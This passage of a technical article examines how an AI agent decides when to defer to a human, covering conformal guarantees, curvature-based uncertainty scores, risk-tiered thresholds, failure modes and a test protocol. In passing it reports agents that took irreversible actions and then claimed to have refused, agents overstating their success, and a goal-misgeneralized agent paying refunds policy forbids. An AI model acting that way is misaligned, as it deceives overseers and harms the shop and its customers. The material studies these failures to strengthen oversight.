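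This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor score leads to more questions instead of more failures. With a target of 85%, the language model PaLM-2L needed help in 67% of kitchen scenarios. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, also met the target but needed help in 86%.

The guarantee requires at least 99 labelled cases to tolerate a 1% failure rate, and at least 999 to tolerate 0.1%. With fewer, the set has to include every option, so the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios, which took them up to four hours to label. They also aimed for a higher success rate than they promised, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular scenarios they had drawn. By their formula, promising 85% with 400 scenarios means aiming for about 89%.

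The guarantee has a serious gap when used for deferral. It covers the robot and its helper together, assuming the helper always chooses correctly, but doesn't limit the error rate among the actions the robot takes alone. If the robot asks for help in 67% of scenarios and the whole system fails in 15%, all the failures could occur in the 33% where it doesn't ask, so up to 45% of its unassisted actions could be wrong.

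Conformal risk control, a more general method that *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes, partly closes this gap. It limits the expected value of any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes. For the refund agent, the loss can be 1 when a step is wrong and the agent didn't defer it, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only reduce this loss. If the threshold leaves $k$ undeferred errors among $n$ labelled steps, the method accepts it when

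$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit the shop has fixed in advance. In the earlier example, deferring the top 100 of 1,000 steps leaves 30 errors, which satisfies a limit of 3.1%. The limit applies to undeferred errors as a share of all steps, so the error rate among undeferred steps can be somewhat higher.

### Better scores mean fewer questions

If the guarantee holds for any score, the reason to improve the score is to make the agent ask for help less often. *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) kept KnowNo's multiple-choice format and used Bayesian inference to adjust the model's confidence based on the scene and general knowledge about the world. An earlier version, LAP, multiplied each option's probability by a feasibility score. One form of this score was 0 if the option mentioned an object that wasn't in the scene. Another was the probability that a language model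 answered "True" when asked whether the action was possible and safe. The second form could rule out putting the metal bowl in the microwave, leaving only one option, so the agent didn't need to ask.

In kitchen tasks with a real robot, Mullen and Manocha found that, at a 70% success rate, the robot asked for help 42% of the time with LAP and 63% of the time with KnowNo's score. They compared the two over a range of thresholds, so this result concerns the quality of the score and adds no new guarantee. The tasks were all variations on picking things up and moving them.

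The procedure could use a curvature method's adjusted probabilities, which average over the weights, in the same way. In the two-weight model, the toaster return and the gift subscription both had an approval probability of 0.90, so ordinary probabilities always give them the same prediction set. With a prior precision of 0.1, the adjusted probabilities were 0.90 for the toaster and 0.83 for the subscription. If calibration set the cut-off at 0.15, the toaster's set would contain only "approve", while the subscription's would also contain "refuse", at 0.17, and the agent would stop. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces the number of questions in practice.

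### The exchangeability assumption

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. A shop that calibrates in June and starts selling subscriptions in July violates this requirement, so it loses the guarantee when epistemic uncertainty is highest.

Even under exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average across all requests. If 95% of requests are toaster returns and 5% are subscriptions, the shop can meet a 95% target by getting every toaster return right and every subscription wrong. Calibrating each category separately avoids this, but requires enough labelled cases in each.

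*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) measured how far thresholds miss their target when they are set on one kind of question and used on another. It tested 19 uncertainty scores, none based on curvature, with thresholds set to catch a chosen share of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. For the score P(True), thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions missed the intended share by 3.5 percentage points on average, while thresholds set on mathematics problems missed it by 25.5 points. For semantic entropy, the corresponding errors were 3.5 and 7.3 points.

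Recalibrating a score on data that doesn't match the task can be worse than not recalibrating it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one calibrator, fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, did worse than the raw token probabilities.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends setting one threshold on familiar data and another on deliberately shifted data, then using the stricter of the two. This method had the fewest violations in the paper's experiments, though it still needs testing on other kinds of shift. For its shifted data, the shop could use a product category it left out of training.

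### When deferral changes the later steps

If a colleague takes over at step 3 and changes the agent's note from "digital product" to "recurring service", every later step follows a note that the agent would not have written, so the scores for those steps change. A threshold that the shop set using runs without deferral may then produce more or fewer deferrals than planned and a different error rate.

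ReDAct has this problem because Piatrashyn and colleagues chose its threshold from runs in which the small model acted alone, picking the value that would have produced the desired number of handovers. They acknowledge that handovers shift later scores, although the effect was small in their tests. They suggest a warm-up run with deferral switched on, in which the developer adjusts the threshold until the number of handovers is right. This controls the reviewers' workload but not the error rate.

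KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one case. The task's score is the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step, and one cut-off set from these scores applies at every step. The calibration tasks follow the correct path from start to finish. The robot does too, as long as each prediction set contains the correct action and the helper picks it, so asking for help doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Separate guarantees for each step would be much weaker because, as Lin and colleagues point out, their failure rates can add up, so 20 steps at 1% each allow a 20% failure rate for the task.

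A robot arm sorting toy food with a target of 75% completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. However, it asked for help in 92% of tasks. A refund agent that interrupted someone that often would save the shop little.

If colleagues sometimes make mistakes, the most direct solution is to calibrate on complete runs with deferral switched on. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) did this for agents that defer to a larger model in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*. They ran whole tasks at each candidate setting and kept only settings that passed a statistical test for both success rate and deferral rate. The procedure, Learn-Then-Test, makes each test stricter to account for the number of candidates.

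For example, the shop might try ten thresholds and accept a 10% chance of approving a bad one. Each threshold must then pass its test at the 1% level. With 200 tasks, a threshold passes the test for a failure rate below 5% only if at most 3 tasks fail. Each threshold needs its own runs, because the threshold affects what happens during a run. The shop therefore needs 2,000 tasks, which is realistic only in a simulated copy of its systems.

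If no setting passes, Farzaneh and Simeone's agent never defers, which protects the budget for calls to the larger model. A refund agent should instead send every payment to a person. Farzaneh and Simeone also found that long reasoning can make a model overconfident in a poor action and therefore less likely to defer. A developer who changes how long the agent may reason should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

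Once the agent is live, the shop can record the agent's draft for each deferred step and compare it with the colleague's decision. It learns much less about the steps the agent didn't defer, so it needs to audit a random sample of them. If it checks 90 of 900 and finds 3 errors, it should count them as about 30 when it redraws the curve. Auditing only the complaints would miss customers who were wrongly paid and didn't report it.

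Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal guarantees can extend to data that an agent's own actions have changed. The general method takes far too much computation, but they derived workable versions for some kinds of change. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two approaches in this area, reweighting the calibration data and updating the rule as results arrive. With reweighting, if steps that follow a colleague's note become three times as common, each such step in the calibration data counts three times, but this ratio is hard to know.

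### Lower thresholds for actions that are hard to undo

Using one threshold for every action is simple to calibrate and explain, but it means that looking up an order and deleting an account get the same threshold. The cost rule gives each action its own threshold on the estimated error rate, $h + c/L$, where $h$ is the colleague's error rate, $c$ is the review cost and $L$ is the loss from an error. The values of $L$ below are invented, with $h$ set to 2% and $c$ to 5 dollars.

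| Action | Loss from an error | Defer when the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | $1 | Never |
| Save a draft reply | $20 | 27% |
| Issue a refund | $200 | 4.5% |
| Delete a customer's account | $5,000 | 2.1% |

However serious the action, the threshold falls towards the colleague's error rate, not towards zero.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) presents a similar scheme, StepGate, for passing steps from a small model to a larger one. StepGate has four risk tiers, from read-only actions to destructive ones. It requires more confidence in the higher tiers, but never treats low uncertainty as permission to act. The tier depends on the whole tool call, since the same tool may delete one email or a whole mailbox.

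The evidence that risk tiers help is still limited. On 52 test steps, with the same number of handovers, StepGate completed 82.7% of tasks both with and without the risk information. It carried out two wrong high-risk actions with the information and three without. The argument for variable thresholds therefore rests mainly on the cost rule.

The tier should also reflect what depends on the step. A note that classifies a subscription is easy to edit, but an error in it can do as much harm as an error in the payment it determines. The check also has to come before the action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested 17 leading models, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

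### One estimate from several scores

These thresholds apply to an error rate, which a raw curvature score doesn't provide. A small regression on labelled steps can supply it, and can use token probabilities as well:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log v + \beta_2 u)}}$$

Here $v$ is the curvature variance, and $u$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that express the decision. Because the formula uses the logarithm of $v$, multiplying every variance by the same constant changes only $\beta_0$. The score's arbitrary scale therefore doesn't affect the regression's predictions, although the prior precision can still affect the ranking. The shop should fit the regression on one set of tasks and check its calibration on another.

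Suppose the model gives its chosen action a probability of 0.90 in each of 1,000 steps, and the agent defers when the estimated error rate exceeds 4.5%. Of these steps, 800 have low curvature variance and a 4% error rate, and 200 have high variance and a 15% error rate. Based on token probability alone, the estimated error rate is about 6% for every step, so the agent would defer all 1,000. With the curvature score included, it would defer only the 200 high-variance steps.

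Bakman and colleagues tested combinations of their 19 scores using 100 labelled cases. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score chooses cases to reject at random and 1 if it chooses perfectly. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems, the best single score reached 0.72. Averaging the raw scores gave only 0.44, because they were on different scales. Converting each score to a probability that the answer was correct and then fitting a linear model gave 0.75.

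More inputs don't always help. Younesi's predictor had an AUROC of 0.57 with token uncertainty alone and 0.83 with all its inputs, but 0.89 with all of them except the risk information. Its calibration error was also higher with all the inputs (21%) than with token uncertainty alone (8%). With so few labelled steps, some of these differences may come from overfitting, which is a reason to start with two or three scores.

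A combined error estimate can also hide the distinction that motivated the curvature score. The lamp-or-kettle message and the gift subscription both have a high chance of error, but a colleague can help only with the subscription. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* estimates epistemic and intrinsic uncertainty separately, then combines them with a trained network. The output of a network trained only to predict failure would still not show who could prevent it.

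The shop can instead train the regression to predict the benefit of deferring. This requires steps for which the shop has checked both the agent's draft and a colleague's independent decision. The outcome is 1 if only the colleague was right, −1 if only the agent was right, and 0 otherwise, so its average is the agent's error rate minus the colleague's, $p - h$. The agent defers when the prediction exceeds $c/L$, or 2.5 percentage points for an ordinary refund. The curvature score is the only input that could separate the subscription from the lamp-or-kettle message.

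## How curvature scores fail

Some failures of curvature scores come from shortcuts, such as estimating the curvature from stand-in data or sampling the weights without linearizing the network. The five failures below can occur even when the software computes the curvature exactly.

### Redundant weights

The classical justification for the Laplace approximation assumes a regular model, meaning that different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no flat directions. The posterior of such a model approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, with the inverse Fisher matrix as its covariance. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) explains that neural networks are singular, meaning not regular. Many weight settings give the same function, and the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network has flat directions at essentially every setting.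 The paper concludes that the Laplace approximation is invalid for these networks, however much data there is.

A model with two weights shows the problem. Let the output be

$$y = abx$$

and suppose the correct output is always zero. Any pair with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ is then correct, so the correct settings form a cross. Take 100 training cases at $x = 1$ whose labels average zero, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. Training ends at $a = b = 0$, the centre of the cross. The gradient of the output is $(bx, ax)$, which is zero there, so the Fisher matrix is zero too. The Gaussian is therefore just the prior, a round blob, while the exact posterior lies along the arms of the cross.

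| Method | Variance of the output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.007 |
| Laplace with sampled weights | 1 |
| Laplace with a linearized network | 0 |

With a million cases the exact variance would be close to zero, but the two Laplace figures would stay at 1 and 0.

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies such models, describes the loss near the correct settings with a number $\lambda$. The volume of weight settings with error below $t$ shrinks roughly as $t^\lambda$ as $t$ decreases. A regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. For a small network with 21 weights, Murfet and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 10.5 for a regular model, so the loss near the correct settings was far from quadratic.

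Their test of predictions is weaker evidence. They fixed a small network's early layers, compared ways of averaging over the remaining layers' weights, and fitted the average error as $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases. In one network, $C$ was 3.2 when they used a long simulation to average over the last layer's posterior, 5.3 when they used only the trained weights, and about 1,121 when they used a last-layer Laplace approximation. But the output is linear in the last layer's weights and the noise is Gaussian, so with a Gaussian prior the exact posterior for that layer is also Gaussian, and Laplace should have matched the simulation. The gap probably comes from how the researchers computed the approximation, for instance by inverting a nearly singular matrix.

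Defenders of curvature methods can reply that a deferral score needs a useful spread of predictions, not the exact posterior over weights. The linearized variance ignores directions that change no prediction, and the kernel posterior starts from the flat directions. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help at the centre of the cross, where changing either weight leaves the linearized network's output the same. A large gap between the linearized and sampled variances is a warning sign, although the sampled variance can also be wrong because the draws underfit. Another warning sign is that the ranking of requests changes when the shop retrains the network to the same accuracy.

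### Confident errors

A curvature score estimates how much a prediction would vary, which is only part of the prediction's error. Nodet and George split the expected squared error into a variance and a squared bias. The training data are enough to estimate the variance, but the bias depends on the correct answer, which is unknown.

Suppose a former employee wrongly approved 100 gift subscriptions. If the two-weight logistic model learns to approve them with a probability of 0.90, their logit variance is 0.10, the same as for toasters. Another thousand wrong approvals would lower the score further. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) makes the general point that a posterior only ranks the hypotheses it is given. A hypothesis with a probability close to one may only be less useless than the others. An ensemble trained on the same records would share the error,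 and ensemble members tend to disagree less as models get larger.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) argue in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* that curvature can expose such errors after all. They hypothesize that a language model stores well-supported facts in flat regions of the loss and "stubborn" errors, which it repeats with confidence, in sharp regions. Their method has four steps.

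1. The model answers a question, and a separate program picks out the key name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. A backward pass gives the gradient $g$ of the loss on that name, with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
3. The software adds random noise to the numbers that encode the question and computes the gradient again, giving $g'$.
4. The score is $\lVert g \rVert\,(1 - \cos(g, g'))$, so it is high when the gradient is long and the noise changes its direction.

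High curvature indicates uncertainty in Liew and colleagues' method but knowledge in the Laplace approximation because the two use different losses. Laplace uses the loss summed over the training cases, while Liew and colleagues use the loss on one answer, with the model's own answer as the label. For a binary answer with probability $p$ and logit gradient $J$, the largest Gauss-Newton curvature of that single loss is $p(1-p)\lVert J \rVert^2$, which grows with the length of the gradient, as the Laplace variance does.

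Liew and colleagues tested the score on questions for which five sampled answers agreed in meaning. Across two Llama models and three question sets, its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.70 to 0.78. It beat all six other methods in every comparison, by 0.005 to 0.12. They also computed the true curvature for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors. The true curvature had a correlation of 0.86 with the score and was, on average, 2.5 times as high for the errors as for the facts.

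There are several reasons to doubt the explanation.

- The default noise is 8 to 47 times as long as the original encoding of the question, depending on the model, whereas the supporting theory covers only small changes. Putting an irrelevant sentence such as "I just drank a coffee" in the prompt worked about as well as the noise.
- The theory assumes that $g$ is zero before the noise is added. The score would then be zero for every answer.
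- If the noise wipes out the question, the cosine may be similar for all answers, leaving little more than the length of $g$. Liew and colleagues never tested that length alone.
- The curvature comparison included any answer with a probability above 80%. With equal gradient lengths, facts at 97% and errors at 92% would produce the same ratio of 2.5.
- In a test on the full question sets, the method ranked first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers relabelled the answers by word overlap instead of similarity of meaning, it ranked first in only six.

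The method may detect some confident errors, but these results don't show that curvature is the reason. No independent replication appears to exist. Anyone using the score should first compare it with the length of $g$ alone and with the probability of the name alone. Liew and colleagues also expect the score to flag rare true facts, which a model has to memorize in much the same way as errors. They consider this acceptable caution when the stakes are high. A refund agent, for example, could defer on a correct policy it learned from four cases.

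The Laplace variance was never meant to measure bias. The second model and the random audits described earlier can catch some of what it misses. The sign that it is missing bias is wrong decisions among those with the lowest scores.

### Weights trained by reinforcement learning

Laplace methods assume that training ended at the minimum of a penalized likelihood loss, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* states. But developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase the reward for the model's own outputs, so the resulting weights may not minimize any likelihood loss.

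An engineer can test this by measuring the slope of the likelihood loss at the deployed weights. In the two-weight logistic model, with four approved subscriptions and the subscription weight held at 2.2, the slope is 1.80 and the curvature is 1.36. Dividing the slope by the curvature puts the minimum about 1.3 away, or 1.5 posterior standard deviations, so the Gaussian is centred in the wrong place.

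One possible reply is that reinforcement learning is already a form of Bayesian inference. Many methods penalize the model for drifting from its starting version $\pi_0$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, but it gives a distribution over outputs, while the Laplace approximation needs one over weights. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to approve or refuse a refund, and approving earns a reward of 1 while refusing earns 0. The best policy approves with probability 0.73 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.99995 if $\beta = 0.1$. The extra confidence comes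 from the engineer's choice of $\beta$, not from additional cases. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) showed in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that a popular method based on the analogy with Bayesian inference can do badly even on very basic problems. An agent also has to consider what it would learn from its actions.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) define a posterior over the weights in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy would. Their posterior is proportional to $\phi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $\phi(w)$ is the prior and $G_n(w)$ is the average regret estimated from $n$ runs. They acknowledge that how this posterior relates to the weights that training actually reaches is an open question.

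They tested the theory's predictions in a small grid where a simulated mouse learns to find cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. During training, the mouse first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimate of $\lambda$ rose. In the last phase, the estimate gradually fell in every training run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. A curvature score could similarly drift during training while the agent's decisions stay the same.

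Reinforcement learning also seems to move weights in different directions from supervised training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after training on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning. Part of this difference came from rounding, since a higher learning rate made most of it disappear. A more lasting difference was that reinforcement learning avoided the strongest directions of the pretrained weight matrices and, according to the paper's theory, moved through directions of low curvature.

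Zhu and colleagues' result suggests a problem for curvature scores, although they did not study uncertainty. A Gaussian fitted to supervised data is widest in the low-curvature directions. If the agent learned the subscription policy from a thousand graded refunds during reinforcement learning, the supervised curvature is computed without those refunds, so the score may stay high even though the agent has mastered the policy. Recomputing the Fisher matrix on the refunds could produce a low score for a policy the agent has not mastered, because the calculation leaves out the rewards and treats every case as informative.

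Changes in confidence also distort the score. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the approval probability for toasters from 0.90 to 0.999. Each of the 100 training cases then adds 0.001 to the curvature instead of 0.09. The logit variance rises from 0.10 to 0.91, while the standard deviation of the probability falls to a thirtieth of its old value. So the two versions of the score move in opposite directions, even though the shop has collected no new cases.

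Reinforcement learning can cause such increases in confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, steadily raised its confidence on competition mathematics. A measure of calibration error for overconfident answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO raised the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, which makes errors harder to identify.

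No one appears to have published a test of a Laplace approximation fitted to language-model weights trained with reinforcement learning. Results from smaller systems are mixed.

- *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Laplace approximation based on a diffusion policy's usual training loss gave uninformative estimates. The researchers therefore derived a last-layer version that matches how the policy chooses actions.
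- In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025), one Laplace variant's uncertainty stayed almost constant as the agent gathered observations. Another variant, which added up the evidence over time, grew more confident but never settled.
- *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) built an approximate posterior for an agent that learns the value of its actions. It matched a much larger ensemble-based agent on a set of exploration tasks. The researchers left safety applications to future work.

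The most practical remedy is to end with supervised training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. A shop could train a small adapter on its own decided cases as the last step and fit the Laplace approximation to the adapter alone. The assumption that the weights are at a minimum of the loss would then be roughly true for the adapter, but the approximation would not cover the frozen weights.

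### Unfamiliar inputs with small gradients

A request with a short output gradient $J$ gets a low variance, just as the order for three toasters got a high one. The variance can never exceed

$$\frac{\lVert J \rVert^2}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior precision. This limit applies even to an unfamiliar request, when no training case constrained the weights involved.

The model $y = abx$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the term $abx$ is part of the refund agent's logit, and $x$ is 1 when the recipient has moved abroad. No training case had this feature, so weight decay has shrunk $a$ and $b$ to 0.1 each. The gradient is $(0.1, 0.1)$, and with a prior precision of 1 the feature adds only 0.02 to the logit variance, whereas a routine toaster return has a variance of 0.10. Under the exact posterior, $ab$ would have a variance of 1, as would a single weight in a linear model. The curvature-based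 estimate is much lower because shrinking both weights also shrank the gradient.

Gradients of the loss shrink when the model is very confident, as do the gradients behind the isotropic score. Liew and colleagues found that their score's AUROC on one question set fell from 0.70 to 0.49 when they took gradients from Llama-2's output layer instead of its last transformer block. They attribute the drop to this shrinkage, which a variance computed on the logits avoids.

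When the gradient is short, small weight changes would not alter the decision, so a low score is correct near the trained weights. But a network trained on a few overseas orders might have ended up with much larger values of $a$ and $b$, and the score does not reflect that possibility. One repair is to divide the kernel score by $\lVert J \rVert^2$, which gives the share of the gradient that the training cases don't account for. However, a tiny gradient in an unusual direction then gets a high score even if it could never change the decision. A sign of the short-gradient problem is a new category that scores below routine requests, as clothing pictures did in the smallest network of the sketched-Lanczos tests.

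### Doubt about the goal

A curvature score misses doubt about what a customer wants, as with the lamp-or-kettle message. It can also miss a mistake in the agent's goal. Suppose that in all the shop's training cases, the refund that pleased the customer was also the one the policy required. The agent may have learned to please customers rather than follow the policy. When a customer requests a refund that the policy forbids, the agent can be certain that paying it will please them, so it pays without asking a human.

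Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous case as a shift from training, where pursuing a proxy earns the same reward as pursuing the true goal in almost every situation, to deployment, where it almost never does.

If the training data can't separate the two goals at all, an exact posterior with a suitable prior would keep both, and the doubt would count as epistemic. A Gaussian around one solution covers only the goal that training happened to reach. Even the exact posterior may prefer the proxy if it is simpler. In the theory of Elliott and colleagues, a simple policy with more regret beats a complex one until the number of runs $n$ reaches a critical value $n^*$, where

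$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

$\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the better policy, and $\Delta G$ is the regret that policy saves per run. Suppose $\Delta\lambda$ is 5 and the proxy loses 1 unit of reward whenever the goals differ. The posterior switches to the true goal after about 4,200 runs if the goals differ in one run out of 100, and after about 54,500 if they differ in one out of 1,000. Until the switch, even a perfect Bayesian calculation would favour the wrong goal.

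*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether asking for help protects an agent from this failure. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The agent could hand any move to an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels.

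Five triggers based on the agent's action probabilities improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of these triggers. A detector of unusual internal states only matched random asking.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers directly on the test levels. The one that received the game image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. The features apparently contained no information about the coin. None of the triggers used curvature, but a last-layer curvature score would depend on the same features, so it should also fail to detect the coin.

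An agent may not use evidence of its mistake even when it has that evidence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit targets in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited targets in the worst order, the agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly. The agent received its past rewards as input throughout, so it could in principle have detected the problem.

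The best reply is to represent doubt about the goal directly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a last-layer Laplace approximation to a reward model. Reward models are trained by maximum likelihood on people's choices between two answers, so the Laplace assumptions fit them better than they fit the agent. The posterior covers about 512 weights, and the system uses it to choose which comparisons to show people. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that ensembles remain the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Either method can represent doubt only between goals the reward model can express. If the reward model has no input for the shop's refund policy, neither method can represent the doubt that matters here.

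The CoinRun result also supports a cheap precaution, which is to send a small random share of decisions to a colleague whatever their scores.

### Symptoms and checks

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant weights | Linearized and sampled variances differ widely | Compute both on the same cases, then retrain and compare the rankings |
| Confident errors | Wrong decisions have some of the lowest scores | Audit a random sample of low-scoring decisions against an independent source |
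| Weights trained by reinforcement learning | The likelihood loss still slopes at the deployed weights | Measure the distance to the estimated minimum in posterior standard deviations |
| Small gradients on unfamiliar inputs | A category left out of training scores below routine requests | Record the gradient's length with each score and compare the two |
| Wrong or unclear goal | The agent asks only after the damage, or never | Try cases in which the intended goal and a likely proxy require different actions |

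## Testing a deferral rule before use

The shop should test the agent, the score, the threshold and the reviewers together, on tasks it did not use to build or tune any of them. Even if the score identifies errors well, deferring may not reduce them, because a reviewer may repeat the mistake, answer too late or approve the draft without reading it.

### The protocol

1. Freeze the model version, prompts, tools, curvature data and prior precision. Write down the main outcome, and the result that would count as failure, before anyone sees test results.
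2. Fix a deferral budget that the reviewers can handle, say 100 of every 1,000 steps.
3. Set a threshold for the curvature score and for each baseline so that all of them use this budget. Do this on separate tasks with deferral switched on, because handovers change later scores.
4. Run every trigger on the same test tasks in a simulated copy of the shop's systems.
5. Send the deferred cases to real reviewers, through the screen and queue they would use at work. No reviewer should see the same case twice. The agent then finishes the task with the reviewer's decision.
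6. Have someone grade the final result without knowing which trigger ran or who made each decision.
7. Repeat the test with a withheld task type, a changed tool and changed wording, then add training data for the withheld type.
8. Keep every draft, score, decision, delay and grade, including those for steps the agent did not defer, so that an auditor can recompute the results.

Two people should grade a sample of the results independently, because the grades may be less certain than they look. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, software maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference solutions, even though all of them pass the automated tests.

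### Baselines at an equal budget

Any score catches more errors if it defers more cases, so a comparison is fair only if every score defers the same number. The curvature score should be tested against four triggers that take little compute.

- Random deferral shows how much the reviewers contribute when nobody chooses their cases.
- Step number is a strong baseline on long tasks, where failing runs tend to go on longest.
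- Token entropy, averaged over the proposed action, needs no backward pass.
- Temperature-scaled confidence needs one constant, and ranks cases differently from raw confidence only when a decision has more than two options.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) follows a similar plan for question answering. It compares trained confidence scores with token probabilities and the model's own ratings, and includes six question sets not used in training.

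### Errors that remain after review

An error-coverage curve doesn't measure what happens after the agent hands a step to a human, so the test has to measure that too. In the invented example below, the agent makes 60 wrong drafts in 1,000 steps, and each trigger defers 100 of those steps. As before, each error costs $200 and each review costs $5.

| Trigger | Wrong drafts deferred | Corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Errors left | Total cost |
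|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | $12,000 |
| Random | 6 | 5 | 2 | 57 | $11,900 |
| Token entropy | 35 | 20 | 1 | 41 | $8,700 |
| Curvature | 28 | 26 | 1 | 35 | $7,500 |

Token entropy flags more errors, but many of them are on ambiguous messages like the lamp-or-kettle one, where the colleague also has to guess. Deferring by the curvature score prevents more errors, even though the score flags fewer. A real test could easily give the opposite result.

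In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that handing questions to people can improve accuracy very little. They collected answers from over 420 people and from GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the best rule for choosing between its answer and the human one reached 69.3%. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the people 28.4%, so handing all of these over would have made the results worse. The participants were not experts, so a colleague who knows the shop's policy should do better.

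In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied escalation in content moderation. Language models judged whether texts and videos broke a policy, and could also reply that the evidence or the policy's definition was inconclusive. A regression combined these replies with token probabilities and stated confidence to estimate the chance that the model was right. The system escalated items whose estimate fell below a threshold.

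GPT-4o-mini got 135 of roughly 900 text judgements wrong. The combined score detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single score, and escalated 148 items instead of 331. The reported cost was $38, compared with $132 for the best single score and $127 for never escalating.

These savings are overstated because the cost formula credits each caught error twice, first by leaving out its cost and then by subtracting that cost from the total. The published accuracy figures imply that 95 to 100 of the 148 escalated items were errors. Crediting each one once gives a cost of about $125, almost the same as never escalating. A review in this study cost 64% as much as an error, so escalation could save money only if more than 64% of the escalated items were wrong, and the actual share was about that. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they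 misjudged one item in ten, escalation would lose money. The combined score still did much better than the best single score, which would cost about $225 under the same accounting. On videos, the gains varied by model, and some models showed none.

Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. In a 2026 experiment covering 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, low reported confidence was a useful warning on structured questions but had little value on software engineering tasks. The experiment is too small for its exact figures to mean much, but other work on coding agents is consistent with its findings. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work on 100 software tasks and predicted success 73% of the time on average, while the true rate was 35%. An agent that issues refunds through tools may be more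 like the coding agents than the models answering structured questions, so the shop should test on its own tasks.

### How reviewers perform as referrals grow

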